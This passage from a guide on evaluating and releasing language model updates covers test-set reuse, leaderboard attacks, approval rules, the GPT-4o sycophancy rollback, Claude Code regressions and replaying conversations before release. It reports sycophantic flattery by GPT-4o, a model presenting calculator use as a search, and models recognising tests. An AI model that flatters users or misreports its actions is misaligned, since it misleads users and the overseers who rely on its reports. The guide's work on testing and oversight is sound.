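*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a system that runs several approval strategies at once, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives more weight to those that perform better. After each round, it multiplies the weight of each strategy by $e^{-\lambda L}$, where $L$ is the average loss of the strategy's chosen model on new cases and $\lambda$ sets the speed of learning. With $\lambda$ = 1.6, as in the simulations, the weight of a strategy with a loss of 0.4, relative to one with a loss of 0.1,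 falls to 62% of its previous value after one round. After five such rounds, it falls to 9% of its starting value.

The system can also decline to make a prediction and refer the patient to a doctor, which incurs a fixed penalty. If performance changes by no more than a known amount between rounds, this option makes it possible to guarantee that the average loss will stay below that penalty plus a margin.

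In four simulations with different patterns of change, the version with 12 strategies matched or beat the best single strategy. On ten years of intensive care records, where the original model slowly got worse, this version learned to approve nearly every update. On Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018, the average error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars for a model that never changed. The learning system avoided most of that increase, although plain repeated tests did slightly better.

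The guarantee is loose, however. In the simulations, it allowed an average loss of up to 1.6 times the loss assigned to abstaining, and an average over all rounds can hide a very bad month. The guarantee also covers only one measure and needs correct labels for a representative sample in every round. A chatbot can abstain by handing a conversation to a person, but the team would have to decide how bad that is compared with a poor answer.

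### Using the same test cases again

Under Feng and colleagues' 2019 policies, teams collect data from new patients in every round. Teams that can't do this reuse their test cases, which makes lucky results more likely to influence decisions.

With 500 cases and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{500}}\approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

If a team tests 20 equally good candidates whose errors are independent, the one with the highest score will on average score about 1.87 standard errors, or 3.3 points, too high. If the team releases that candidate, it will announce an improvement that doesn't exist.

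Candidates from one team tend to fail on the same cases, so their errors are rarely independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.75, the expected overestimate falls by half, to about 1.7 points. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives this similarity as one reason reusing tests often does less harm than theory predicts.

The problem also affects prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that when developers tune prompts on a set of questions, the winning prompt's score on those questions can be too high. The inflated score sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. They propose fixing a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splitting a separate set of questions into two parts, one to weight the prompts and the other to score them.

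If a team fixes 20 candidates in advance, the bias from choosing the best one is fairly easy to correct. It is harder to correct when each candidate depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 attributes for each example and assigned the labels by chance, so no model could be more than 50% accurate on new data. An imaginary analyst kept attributes that were correlated with the labels in both the training set and a separate holdout set, then combined 500 of them. The resulting model scored over 63% on the holdout set of 10,000 examples because checking every attribute against that set had fitted the model to it.

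Evidence from real benchmarks is more reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a study that collected new test sets for established benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle that found little severe overfitting. But the Kaggle competitors saw only their scores, not the correct answers. A product team that reads each failed case and edits the prompt to fix it learns far more from each round.

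### Telling developers less

The main protection against this kind of overfitting is to limit what developers learn from each test. The best-known methods differ in how much they reveal:

| Method | What developers see | What it protects | What it assumes, besides independent cases from an unchanging population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable holdout | The training result if the hidden set agrees, otherwise a noisy hidden result | The accuracy of every answer | Few results overfit, and the hidden set is very large |
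| Ladder | A new score only after a clear improvement | The accuracy of the best score so far | One overall score and one account per competitor |
| Sequential tests on reused data | Approved or refused | The chance of approving any bad update | A fixed number of candidates and a valid statistical test for each |

Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which calculates each result on both the training set and the hidden set. If the two results are close, for example within about 4 points, the developer sees only the training result and learns that the hidden result is similar. Otherwise, the developer sees the hidden result with random noise added. The method gives a fixed number of these noisy results and then stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the overfitting, though the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points.

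The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. For 20 questions, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 4.5 million hidden cases, even with the smallest budget. Few product teams have that many labelled cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that gives only yes-or-no answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method of the same name for competition leaderboards. A competitor sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Competitors therefore don't see small lucky gains, and the displayed score can change only a limited number of times. With a margin of 5 points, for example, it can improve at most about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many models the competitor submits.

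Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack in which a competitor submits random guesses, keeps the ones that score well and combines them by majority vote. The combined guesses scored much better than chance on an ordinary leaderboard, but their score on the Ladder stayed within the range expected from luck. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed, so the protection had little effect on honest competitors. This version used a margin of one standard error of the difference between two submissions, a practical choice without a formal guarantee.

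The formal version needs a lot of data too. For 20 submissions and a margin of 5 points, its theorem requires about 33,000 cases to keep the error below 10 points with 95% confidence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed also grows with the number of accounts one competitor controls. A similar problem would arise if several teams submitted separately to a company's hidden test and shared their results.

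The Ladder's protection also weakens when models are scored on many measures. A model that sets no overall record may still set one for coding or safety, and each record reveals new information. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the number of test cases needed grows exponentially with the number of measures, up to a limit. They also attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten measures. The attacker falsely came first in 95% of trials when the feedback covered separate tasks, and in 49% when the feedback covered only the overall score. The attacks used thousands of submissions designed to exploit the feedback, so ordinary development may be much safer.

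### Approvals with a reused test set

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) designed a method for the smaller test sets common in medicine. With this method, developers learn only whether each update was approved.

If a developer learns only yes or no from each test, it is possible to count every update they might submit. The first candidate doesn't depend on any answer. The second can depend on the first answer, so there are two possibilities for it, four for the third, and so on. With $T$ candidates, there are $2^T-1$ possible tests, or 32,767 for 15 candidates. The simplest correction divides the allowed chance of error equally among these tests, but each test's share is then so small that many good updates fail.

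The 2022 method wastes less of this allowance. When an update passes, its share of the allowance moves to later tests. This is safe because the guarantee limits the chance of approving even one bad update. A correct approval causes no error, and after a wrong one the guarantee has already failed, so later mistakes can't make it fail again. The method also accounts for similarity between successive updates, since similar models tend to be right by chance on the same cases. In one version, the developer describes its planned updates in advance, and the correction is smaller if the real updates stay close to that plan.

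The researchers first simulated a developer who tried to overfit to a test set of 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed updates were bad. Testing each update separately, with a 10% chance of error each time, led to at least one bad update being approved in 75% of runs. In these tests, the model also appeared to improve when it had become worse. The corrected methods kept the chance of approving any bad update to about 10%.

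In a second simulation, the developer mostly proposed good updates and had 800 test cases. The simplest correction approved two updates on average, and the best new version approved 5.5. The ranking was the same on intensive care records, where the model predicted dangerous drops in blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

### What carries over to language models

The arithmetic of bio-creep applies to any product with more than one measure. The error guarantees require more care to apply, because these studies mostly assume that each case has a correct label and that there is one fixed definition of success.

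A noisy grader can make a loss look smaller than it is. With the judge from the earlier example, which failed 80% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, a true loss of 5 points appears as only 3.5, because each output that goes from good to bad raises the expected number of failures by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A 5-point margin on the judge's scores would allow a true loss of about 7 points. To enforce a true margin of 5, the team should set the margin on the judge's scores at 3.5. As with the earlier correction, this works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both versions, so people still have to grade a sample.

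Running each case several times reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but 500 cases run three times still count as 500 cases, not 1,500. Similarly, ten versions of one complaint give less information than ten unrelated complaints.

The team also has to keep earlier approved versions runnable, since it needs to rerun them whenever the tests change. If the team changes a criterion after a candidate fails, this in effect adds another chance to pass, which none of the methods count.

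Language model products often have many more measures than the two in Feng and colleagues' simulations. With ten independent measures and a 5% error rate for each, an update that changed nothing would have a 40% chance of appearing better on at least one. Before seeing the results, the team should therefore name the measure it expects to improve. Otherwise an update could lose nearly 5 points on nine measures and pass because of a chance gain on the tenth.

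No approval policy can detect a fault that the tests don't measure. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, so a stricter margin would not have stopped the version of GPT-4o it released that month. Tests can also miss rare harm. A model with no serious failures in 500 test cases could plausibly still fail as often as once in 170.

### A usable approval rule

The following rule combines these methods for a team with a sealed set of about 500 cases. It is simpler and somewhat stricter than the 2022 method.

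1. Before training a candidate, the team chooses a few measures and sets a margin for each. It also names one measure that the update must improve, such as the success rate on the kind of request that users complained about. Failures that could cause serious harm have no margin, so one confirmed new failure blocks the release.

2. Developers compare as many candidates as they like on the open suite, then submit one to the sealed set. They can submit no more than four before the team replaces the whole set.

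3. Someone outside the development team runs the candidate and all earlier approved versions on the same cases with the same grader. If there are too many versions, the original, the current version and the best version on each measure are enough to keep losses within one margin of the best.

4. The candidate passes if, compared with each of those versions, its losses are within the margins and the named measure has improved. Allowing a 10% chance of any bad approval across 15 possible tests leaves about 0.7% for each. In the earlier example, with a standard error of 1.3 points and a margin of 5, the measured loss must be less than about 1.7 points.

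5. Developers learn only whether the candidate passed. If they need to see a failed case, it moves to the open suite and the team retires that sealed set.

With the limit of four candidates, an update that leaves a measure unchanged would pass the 1.7-point requirement about nine times in ten. With ten candidates, there would be 1,023 possible tests, and the same update would pass only about half the time. Replacing a quarter of the cases would keep the set more current, but it would not restore the full error allowance, because developers would still have learned something about the remaining cases.

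A team like Cursor's, which can release several versions a day, can't follow all these steps each time. It could run ordinary regression tests on the small releases and, once a month, apply the full rule to all changes since the last version that passed it. If the changes together fail, the team returns to that version, even if every small release since then looked harmless.

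## Releasing an update and responding to complaints

Approval tests can't catch every fault, so teams release updates in stages to limit how many people a fault reaches before someone notices it. They also keep the old version ready in case they have to withdraw the new one.

### Stages of a release

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the public version | Obvious faults in everyday work | Rare faults, and problems of users unlike the staff |
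| Volunteers try it | Detailed reactions from outside the company | Problems of people who would never volunteer |
| Small A/B test | Changes in ratings, complaints and usage compared with the old version | Harm that users like or don't notice |
| Gradual rollout | Rarer faults and unusual combinations of settings | Slow effects, if the rollout is quick |
| Waiting period before the next step | Faults that appear only in long or resumed use | Anything that nobody is looking for |
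| Rollback | Whether the problem disappears with the update | Faults that the old version shares |

The early stages involve too few conversations to find rare failures. Suppose an update causes a serious failure once in 10,000 conversations. If staff have 1,000 conversations with it, there is about a 10% chance that they will see the failure at all. In an A/B test with 50,000 conversations, the chance that it occurs is 99%, but it will probably occur only about five times, and users may not report any of them.

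A/B tests are also slow for small products. The earlier product has 10,000 conversations a week and gets complaints about 5% of them. Suppose an update raises the complaint rate to 5.5%. If half the users get the update, the team needs about 31,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which takes six weeks. If only 5% of users get it, the test takes about eight months. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that A/B tests of coding agents take weeks to give a significant result. A small team will often learn more from reading a few hundred of the new version's conversations than from waiting for a test to detect a change in the complaint rate.

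### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

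The automated tests generally gave good results, and so did the A/B test. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred the chosen candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI used the same kind of signal to help train the model and then to help decide whether to approve it. As in the experiments on training for approval, a model that had learned to please users would do well in both training and the A/B test.

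OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

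The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI then monitored the update over the weekend. By then everyone had it, so stopping it could shorten the harm but not reduce the number of people exposed. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to tell the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Willison, 2025). On Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Changing the prompt was quicker, but it could only reduce the problem, because training had built the tendency to flatter into the model's weights.

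The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Its later account added more specific promises. OpenAI would:

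- test for sycophancy before release
- block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B results look good
- sometimes let volunteers try an update first
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

A sycophancy test mainly guards against a repeat of this failure. Letting testers' judgment block a launch, as promised, could catch new kinds of failure, though testers will sometimes be uneasy about a good update.

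### What OpenAI has since reported about sycophancy

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of realistic conversations. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the low scores may partly reflect the models learning to avoid what the grader penalizes. The card's section on sycophancy doesn't state whether the test conversations were separate from those used in training.

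The card's A/B results are stronger evidence. In random samples of real answers, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The model couldn't have memorised these conversations, because they were new. The figures still depend on how OpenAI decided which answers were sycophantic.

OpenAI also began to test related behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced a test set for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented 596 prompts that cover every part of the Model Spec concerned with text, including personality and tone. GPT-4o followed the specification on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

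Such a suite makes it harder for a rule to have no test at all, as happened with sycophancy in 2025. But it has too few prompts to measure any one rule well, with fewer than three for each of its 225 topics, and most of them are simple and everyday. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the totals too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on updates released in August 2026, has no separate sycophancy score, though the company may still run such a test internally. The report does describe a decision similar to the one in April 2025. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers met OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers in experiments with real users and released the model while it investigated the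 difference.

This time the online experiment measured harmful answers as well as whether users liked the responses, which makes it much better evidence. The simulations were also deliberately harder than ordinary use. But the drop was statistically significant, and an online experiment may contain few conversations as difficult as the simulated ones, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

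### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code users complained for about six weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Two were the lower reasoning effort and the limit on answer length mentioned earlier, and the third was a bug.

| Change | In use | What Anthropic knew before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly weaker results and much shorter waits |
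| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Code reviews and tests found no fault |
| Limits on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of tests found no harm |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer to why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, a bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent piece. The model kept working but became forgetful and repetitive.

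The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and staff who used the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One experiment ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when Anthropic tested public builds. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

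The complaints were hard to interpret because each change affected different users at different times, and the changes' combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

Suppose a bug affects 5% of a product's 10,000 weekly conversations and doubles the complaint rate in those conversations from 5% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 5.25%, well within the usual week-to-week variation. But among the 500 affected conversations, complaints rise from about 25 to 50, which is very unlikely to be chance. To detect this increase, the team has to record each session's version, settings and relevant history, and think to check resumed sessions separately.

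Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and found that the length limits caused a 3% drop in one of the broader tests, with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If a change breaks 8% of cases and fixes 5%, a team needs about 1,100 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point loss.

Users supplied much of the evidence, and Anthropic credits those who sent reports through the product or posted examples that others could reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, though the company hasn't confirmed every claim in the analysis.

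Anthropic had similar difficulties the year before. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Early complaints also looked like normal variation then. Willison's post *Anthropic* quotes two further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the tests didn't show the decline. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. These controls protect users, but they make it more important for a complaint to include the conversation, with the user's permission.

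After the 2026 case, Anthropic said that more staff would use the exact public version and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also said it would add waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. These steps would probably have helped with the length limits. The idle-session bug would have been harder to catch, because staff using the public version would still have had to return to an old session and notice that Claude had become forgetful.

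### Approval in one case, complaints in the other

OpenAI released a bad update partly because users approved of it, while Anthropic found its faults because users complained. Complaints also exposed the GPT-4o problem within days of the full release, but they can mislead, as ratings can. Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort in response to complaints about waiting. The distinction between totals and examples is more useful than the one between ratings and complaints. OpenAI couldn't tell from a higher average rating why users liked HH, and Anthropic couldn't tell from a vague rise in dissatisfaction what was broken. Both companies could learn this from individual conversations.

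Most of these failures came from gaps in test coverage. OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before release, and Anthropic's tests missed both the idle-session bug and the effect of the length limits. Its tests did detect a small loss from the lower reasoning effort, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Neither company's account describes anyone changing a test to suit the model, so these cases are not evidence of test drift.

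Both companies also had problems when they combined changes. OpenAI's changes had looked good separately, and Anthropic says the length limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Testing each change separately helps find the cause of a problem, but the release decision should depend on tests of the complete version users will get.

### From a complaint to a new test

After withdrawing an update, the team first has to reproduce the fault, using the same version, settings and conversation history as the user who reported it. If a fault appears in 20% of attempts, the team has about a 33% chance of missing it in five runs, but only about a 1% chance in 20 runs.

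The team then writes a test for the fault and runs it on both the withdrawn version and the one before it. The withdrawn version should fail and the earlier one should pass, but other results are informative too:

| Withdrawn version | Earlier version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test detects something that the update broke |
| Passes | Passes | The test doesn't reproduce the fault |
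| Fails | Fails | The fault is older than the update, or the test is too strict |
| Passes | Fails | The test measures something that the update improved |

The earlier version of a model won't always pass a good test. With GPT-4o, a good sycophancy test might have failed both the update, HH, and the earlier version, GG, because GG was sycophantic too. If the team had required GG to pass, it might have loosened the test until GG's flattery counted as acceptable. In such a case, the team should try still older versions, or write clearly good and bad answers by hand and check that the test separates them.

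For the idle-session bug, the test can check the software directly instead of judging the quality of answers. It could resume a session after an hour idle, have Claude take two steps, and check that the reasoning behind the first step is still there after the second. A test that required all the old reasoning to remain would fail even if the software worked correctly, because Anthropic intended to clear old reasoning once.

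Anthropic did a similar check by rerunning its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but a test on one known bug gives little idea of how many others the reviewer would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

The repaired version that users receive should then pass the new test. According to InfoQ, one user reported that the length limits were still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Testing the public version would quickly show whether such a report is correct.

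Finally, the team looks for related gaps. It can ask what else the same cause might have affected, and which other rules in the specification have no test. In OpenAI's case, a model rewarded for pleasing people might also encourage anger, impulsive decisions or dependence, which a test for excessive praise would miss. The new tests also need to cover different subjects. Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic found sycophancy in only 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test suite with few examples of either subject could make the problem look minor.

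### Building tests from production traffic

Tests based only on complaints miss the failures users don't report, so several teams now build tests from ordinary use. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that improves small language models and builds two sets of examples from past use. The failure set pairs confirmed errors, of at least three kinds, with corrected answers. The regression set contains correct answers from across the tasks the model already does well, and is 30% to 100% as large as the failure set.

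With 50 failures, the regression set would have between 15 and 50 cases, which may be too few to catch side effects. If an update breaks 2% of what used to work, a set of 15 cases has a 26% chance of including a broken one, and a set of 50 has a 64% chance.

Testing an update on earlier models' failures can also exaggerate its improvement. In OpenAI's August 2026 report, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Some errors are partly random, so if many of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.5 Instant, the selection would make it look worse than it is. But the improvement was about as large on two other sets of questions, one requiring many facts and the other covering medicine, law and finance, so selection probably explains little of it.

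Coding sessions can supply tests that have an objective result. Jha and colleagues built a benchmark called Harvest from requests that Meta's developers typed to a coding assistant. Each task pairs the developer's exact words with tests that should fail before the requested change and pass after it. A language model removes requests that tests can't check, along with any tests unrelated to the change. The system then runs each remaining test three times on the code without the change and counts only the third result, because early runs often fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks.

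The tools and code that these tests depend on at Meta soon change, so the system regularly replaces old tasks with new ones. This keeps the tests current but makes it harder to compare scores over time. The selection is also biased because Harvest uses only requests that led to a change the company accepted, which leaves out those where the assistant failed so badly that the developer gave up.

Harvest also covers only single requests, while many real sessions are longer. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) found that a third of the 4,782 sessions it collected contained at least three user messages. In those sessions, users moved between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and making changes. In the same study, splitting 700 benchmark tasks into several steps roughly doubled the agent's cost but didn't consistently change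 how many tasks it solved.

*SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilds 109 tasks from longer sessions. Many recordings were unusable because the original code was missing, the user's goal was unclear or the session had no result that could be checked. Excluding them makes grading more reliable but probably also removes some of the confused conversations in which users most needed help.

A test that checks only the final result can miss a decline, even when the task is realistic. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) therefore also have a language model review the whole session, including how the agent follows instructions and recovers from mistakes. They run these tests every night on new versions of their own coding agent. Such reviews might detect the forgetfulness and repetition that Claude Code's users noticed.

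### Replaying conversations before release

A team can also estimate before release how a candidate model will behave in use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the last answer from recent conversations and having the candidate write a new one. Automated graders then count undesirable behaviours, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After release, OpenAI repeats the measurement on real answers to check the forecast.

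Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult prompts, were right in 7 of the 13. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, but recognised traditional tests almost every time.

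The method was less successful at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, such as in how tools behave.

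The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. It also replays only one answer at a time, so it could reveal flattering answers if a grader looked for them, but not a user's growing dependence on the chatbot over several weeks. The team still needs a waiting period and conversations with the same users over time to detect that.

OpenAI has since used the method for coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks, another language model can imitate the tools, so the candidate doesn't change real files or systems.

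Replaying conversations raises privacy questions, because people wrote them for another purpose. OpenAI says it used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying information first. Researchers without access to such data can replay WildChat's public conversations. In OpenAI's comparison, estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

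## Governing who may change the model and the tests

The safeguards described so far work only if somebody has the authority to enforce them. They offer little protection if a product manager can open the sealed test set or a team can lower a pass mark it missed. Companies need to decide who may change the model, the tests and the specification. In medicine and a few other fields, regulators also have a say.

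### Who decides what

People who benefit when a candidate passes should not control what counts as passing. They can still propose changes to the tests, because they are often the first to notice a bad one. A medium-sized company could divide the authority like this:

| What changes | Who may propose it | Who approves it | Who can veto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt or settings | Developers | Release owner | Safety lead |
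| Test case or expected answer | Anyone, including support staff | Test owner, after two experts have graded it blind | Specification owner |
| Grader or rubric | Developers or test owner | Test owner, after comparing it with human grades | Specification owner |
| Pass mark or margin | Release owner | A senior manager with no release to deliver | Safety lead |
| Specification | Anyone | Specification owner | Safety lead |
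| Sealed set | Its custodian | Specification owner | Safety lead |

The custodian, who keeps and runs the sealed set, should log every use of it and should not report to the head of the product.

Anyone who uses a veto should give a written reason within a fixed time, such as two working days. A senior manager could overrule the veto, but would have to sign the change record. Without a formal veto, a company can easily set doubts aside, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

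A company with five employees can't fill all these posts, but it can still require that whoever built a candidate model does not approve changes to its tests. Two engineers could swap these jobs with each release, and an outside adviser could hold the sealed test set.

Emergencies need a shorter approval process. One person on call should be able to restore the last approved version without asking anyone, because that version has already passed the tests. A new instruction added to the prompt in a hurry is untested, so it should expire after a few days unless it passes the usual tests.

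### A sample change record

Suppose a bank's chatbot has a suite of 500 tests. Three of them expect it to refuse when a customer asks about her own credit score during a divorce. The record for correcting them might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Three expected answers, from "refuse" to "answer" |
| Proposed by | Head of customer support, 3 March |
| Reason | Specification, rule 4: answer questions about the customer's own finances, whatever prompted them |
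| Evidence | 14 complaints with the same cause; two experts, grading blind, both accepted the new answers |
| Should still fail | Answering a question about an ex-husband's credit score |
| Versions affected | Test suite 31 becomes 32; model versions 7 and 8 rescored |
| Effect on version 7 | 81.0% becomes 80.4% |
| Effect on version 8 | 82.4% becomes 83.0% |
| Grader | Same judge model and instructions |
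| Approved by | Test owner, 6 March, before anyone had scored version 9 |
| How to undo it | Restore suite 31 and rescore |

The correction raises version 8's score and lowers the score of version 7, which refused these questions. The dates show that the correction was made before anyone knew how it would affect the next candidate.

The record of a model update also needs to identify the training data. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends numbering each new batch of data and linking it to the training run that used it. It also recommends recording who labelled each example, when, and with how much confidence. If training on a few complaints turns out to have caused harmful behaviour, the team can then find every model version trained on them.

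### Anthropic's teams and AppLooper's approvals

Anthropic tried several ways of maintaining its tests. It reports that the most effective was to have dedicated evaluation teams own the core infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks and ran the tests themselves.

This arrangement brings knowledge of users into the tests and saves each team from building its own testing software. But product teams then use tests they wrote themselves to check products they want to release. Having a central team own the infrastructure doesn't settle who may change a test's expected answer. A company that copies the arrangement could require the central team to approve every change to an acceptance test, and let product teams freely edit the tests they use only during development.

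*AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) proposes stricter boundaries for a system in which AI agents build an application for one person, the owner. The owner first confirms the requirements, which then stay fixed. Only the development agent may edit the product's code. A testing agent can read the code and try the application in a browser, but can't fix the problems it finds. Other agents simulate users. A separate agent checks whether the owner's earlier complaints still apply, but it may use only what the owner has explicitly said and must abstain when that isn't enough.

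A separate evaluation agent decides whether a candidate is good enough to show the owner. If it is, the system freezes that version and the owner tries the application's main tasks on it. The owner then passes it, returns it or postpones the decision. If the candidate changes after approval, the approval lapses and the new version goes through testing and acceptance again.

This rule prevents a common mistake, in which someone approves a version on Monday and a developer adds a small fix before releasing it on Tuesday. It would make sense to apply the same rule to the tests. If someone changes an expected answer, a grader or a pass mark between approval and release, the team should score the candidate again.

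AppLooper's agents keep revising until one version reaches the threshold, which gives bad versions many chances to pass by luck. A final test on a sealed set would be wise. The AppLooper paper, by He and colleagues, describes the design but does not measure whether it leads to better releases.

They also store simulated users' findings separately from real people's. Other teams should do the same, because "12 users approved" means something different if all 12 were language models.

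### Whose feedback counts

Even when authority over the model and the tests is carefully divided, changes can serve the wrong people if most of the evidence comes from a few users. A random sample of conversations includes users who never complain, but it still gives the most weight to those who use the product most.

Suppose 100 people each have 30 conversations a month with a chatbot, and 900 people each have two. The frequent users are 10% of the people but have 62.5% of the conversations. An update raises the success rate for frequent users by 4 percentage points and lowers it for occasional users by 5. The average success rate rises by 0.6 points if every conversation counts equally, but falls by 4.1 points if every person counts equally.

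Which average is better depends on whom the model serves. A company that sells a tool to professionals may reasonably care most about total use, while a public service should probably count each person equally. The team should choose an average before it sees the results and report each group's results separately.

Both averages leave out people who have stopped using the product. If the update drives away half the occasional users in this example, the overall success rate will rise further, because fewer of the remaining conversations are theirs. To find out why people leave, a team can contact a random sample of former users and keep testing the kinds of request they made. People who never tried the product are harder to reach and may need a separate survey.

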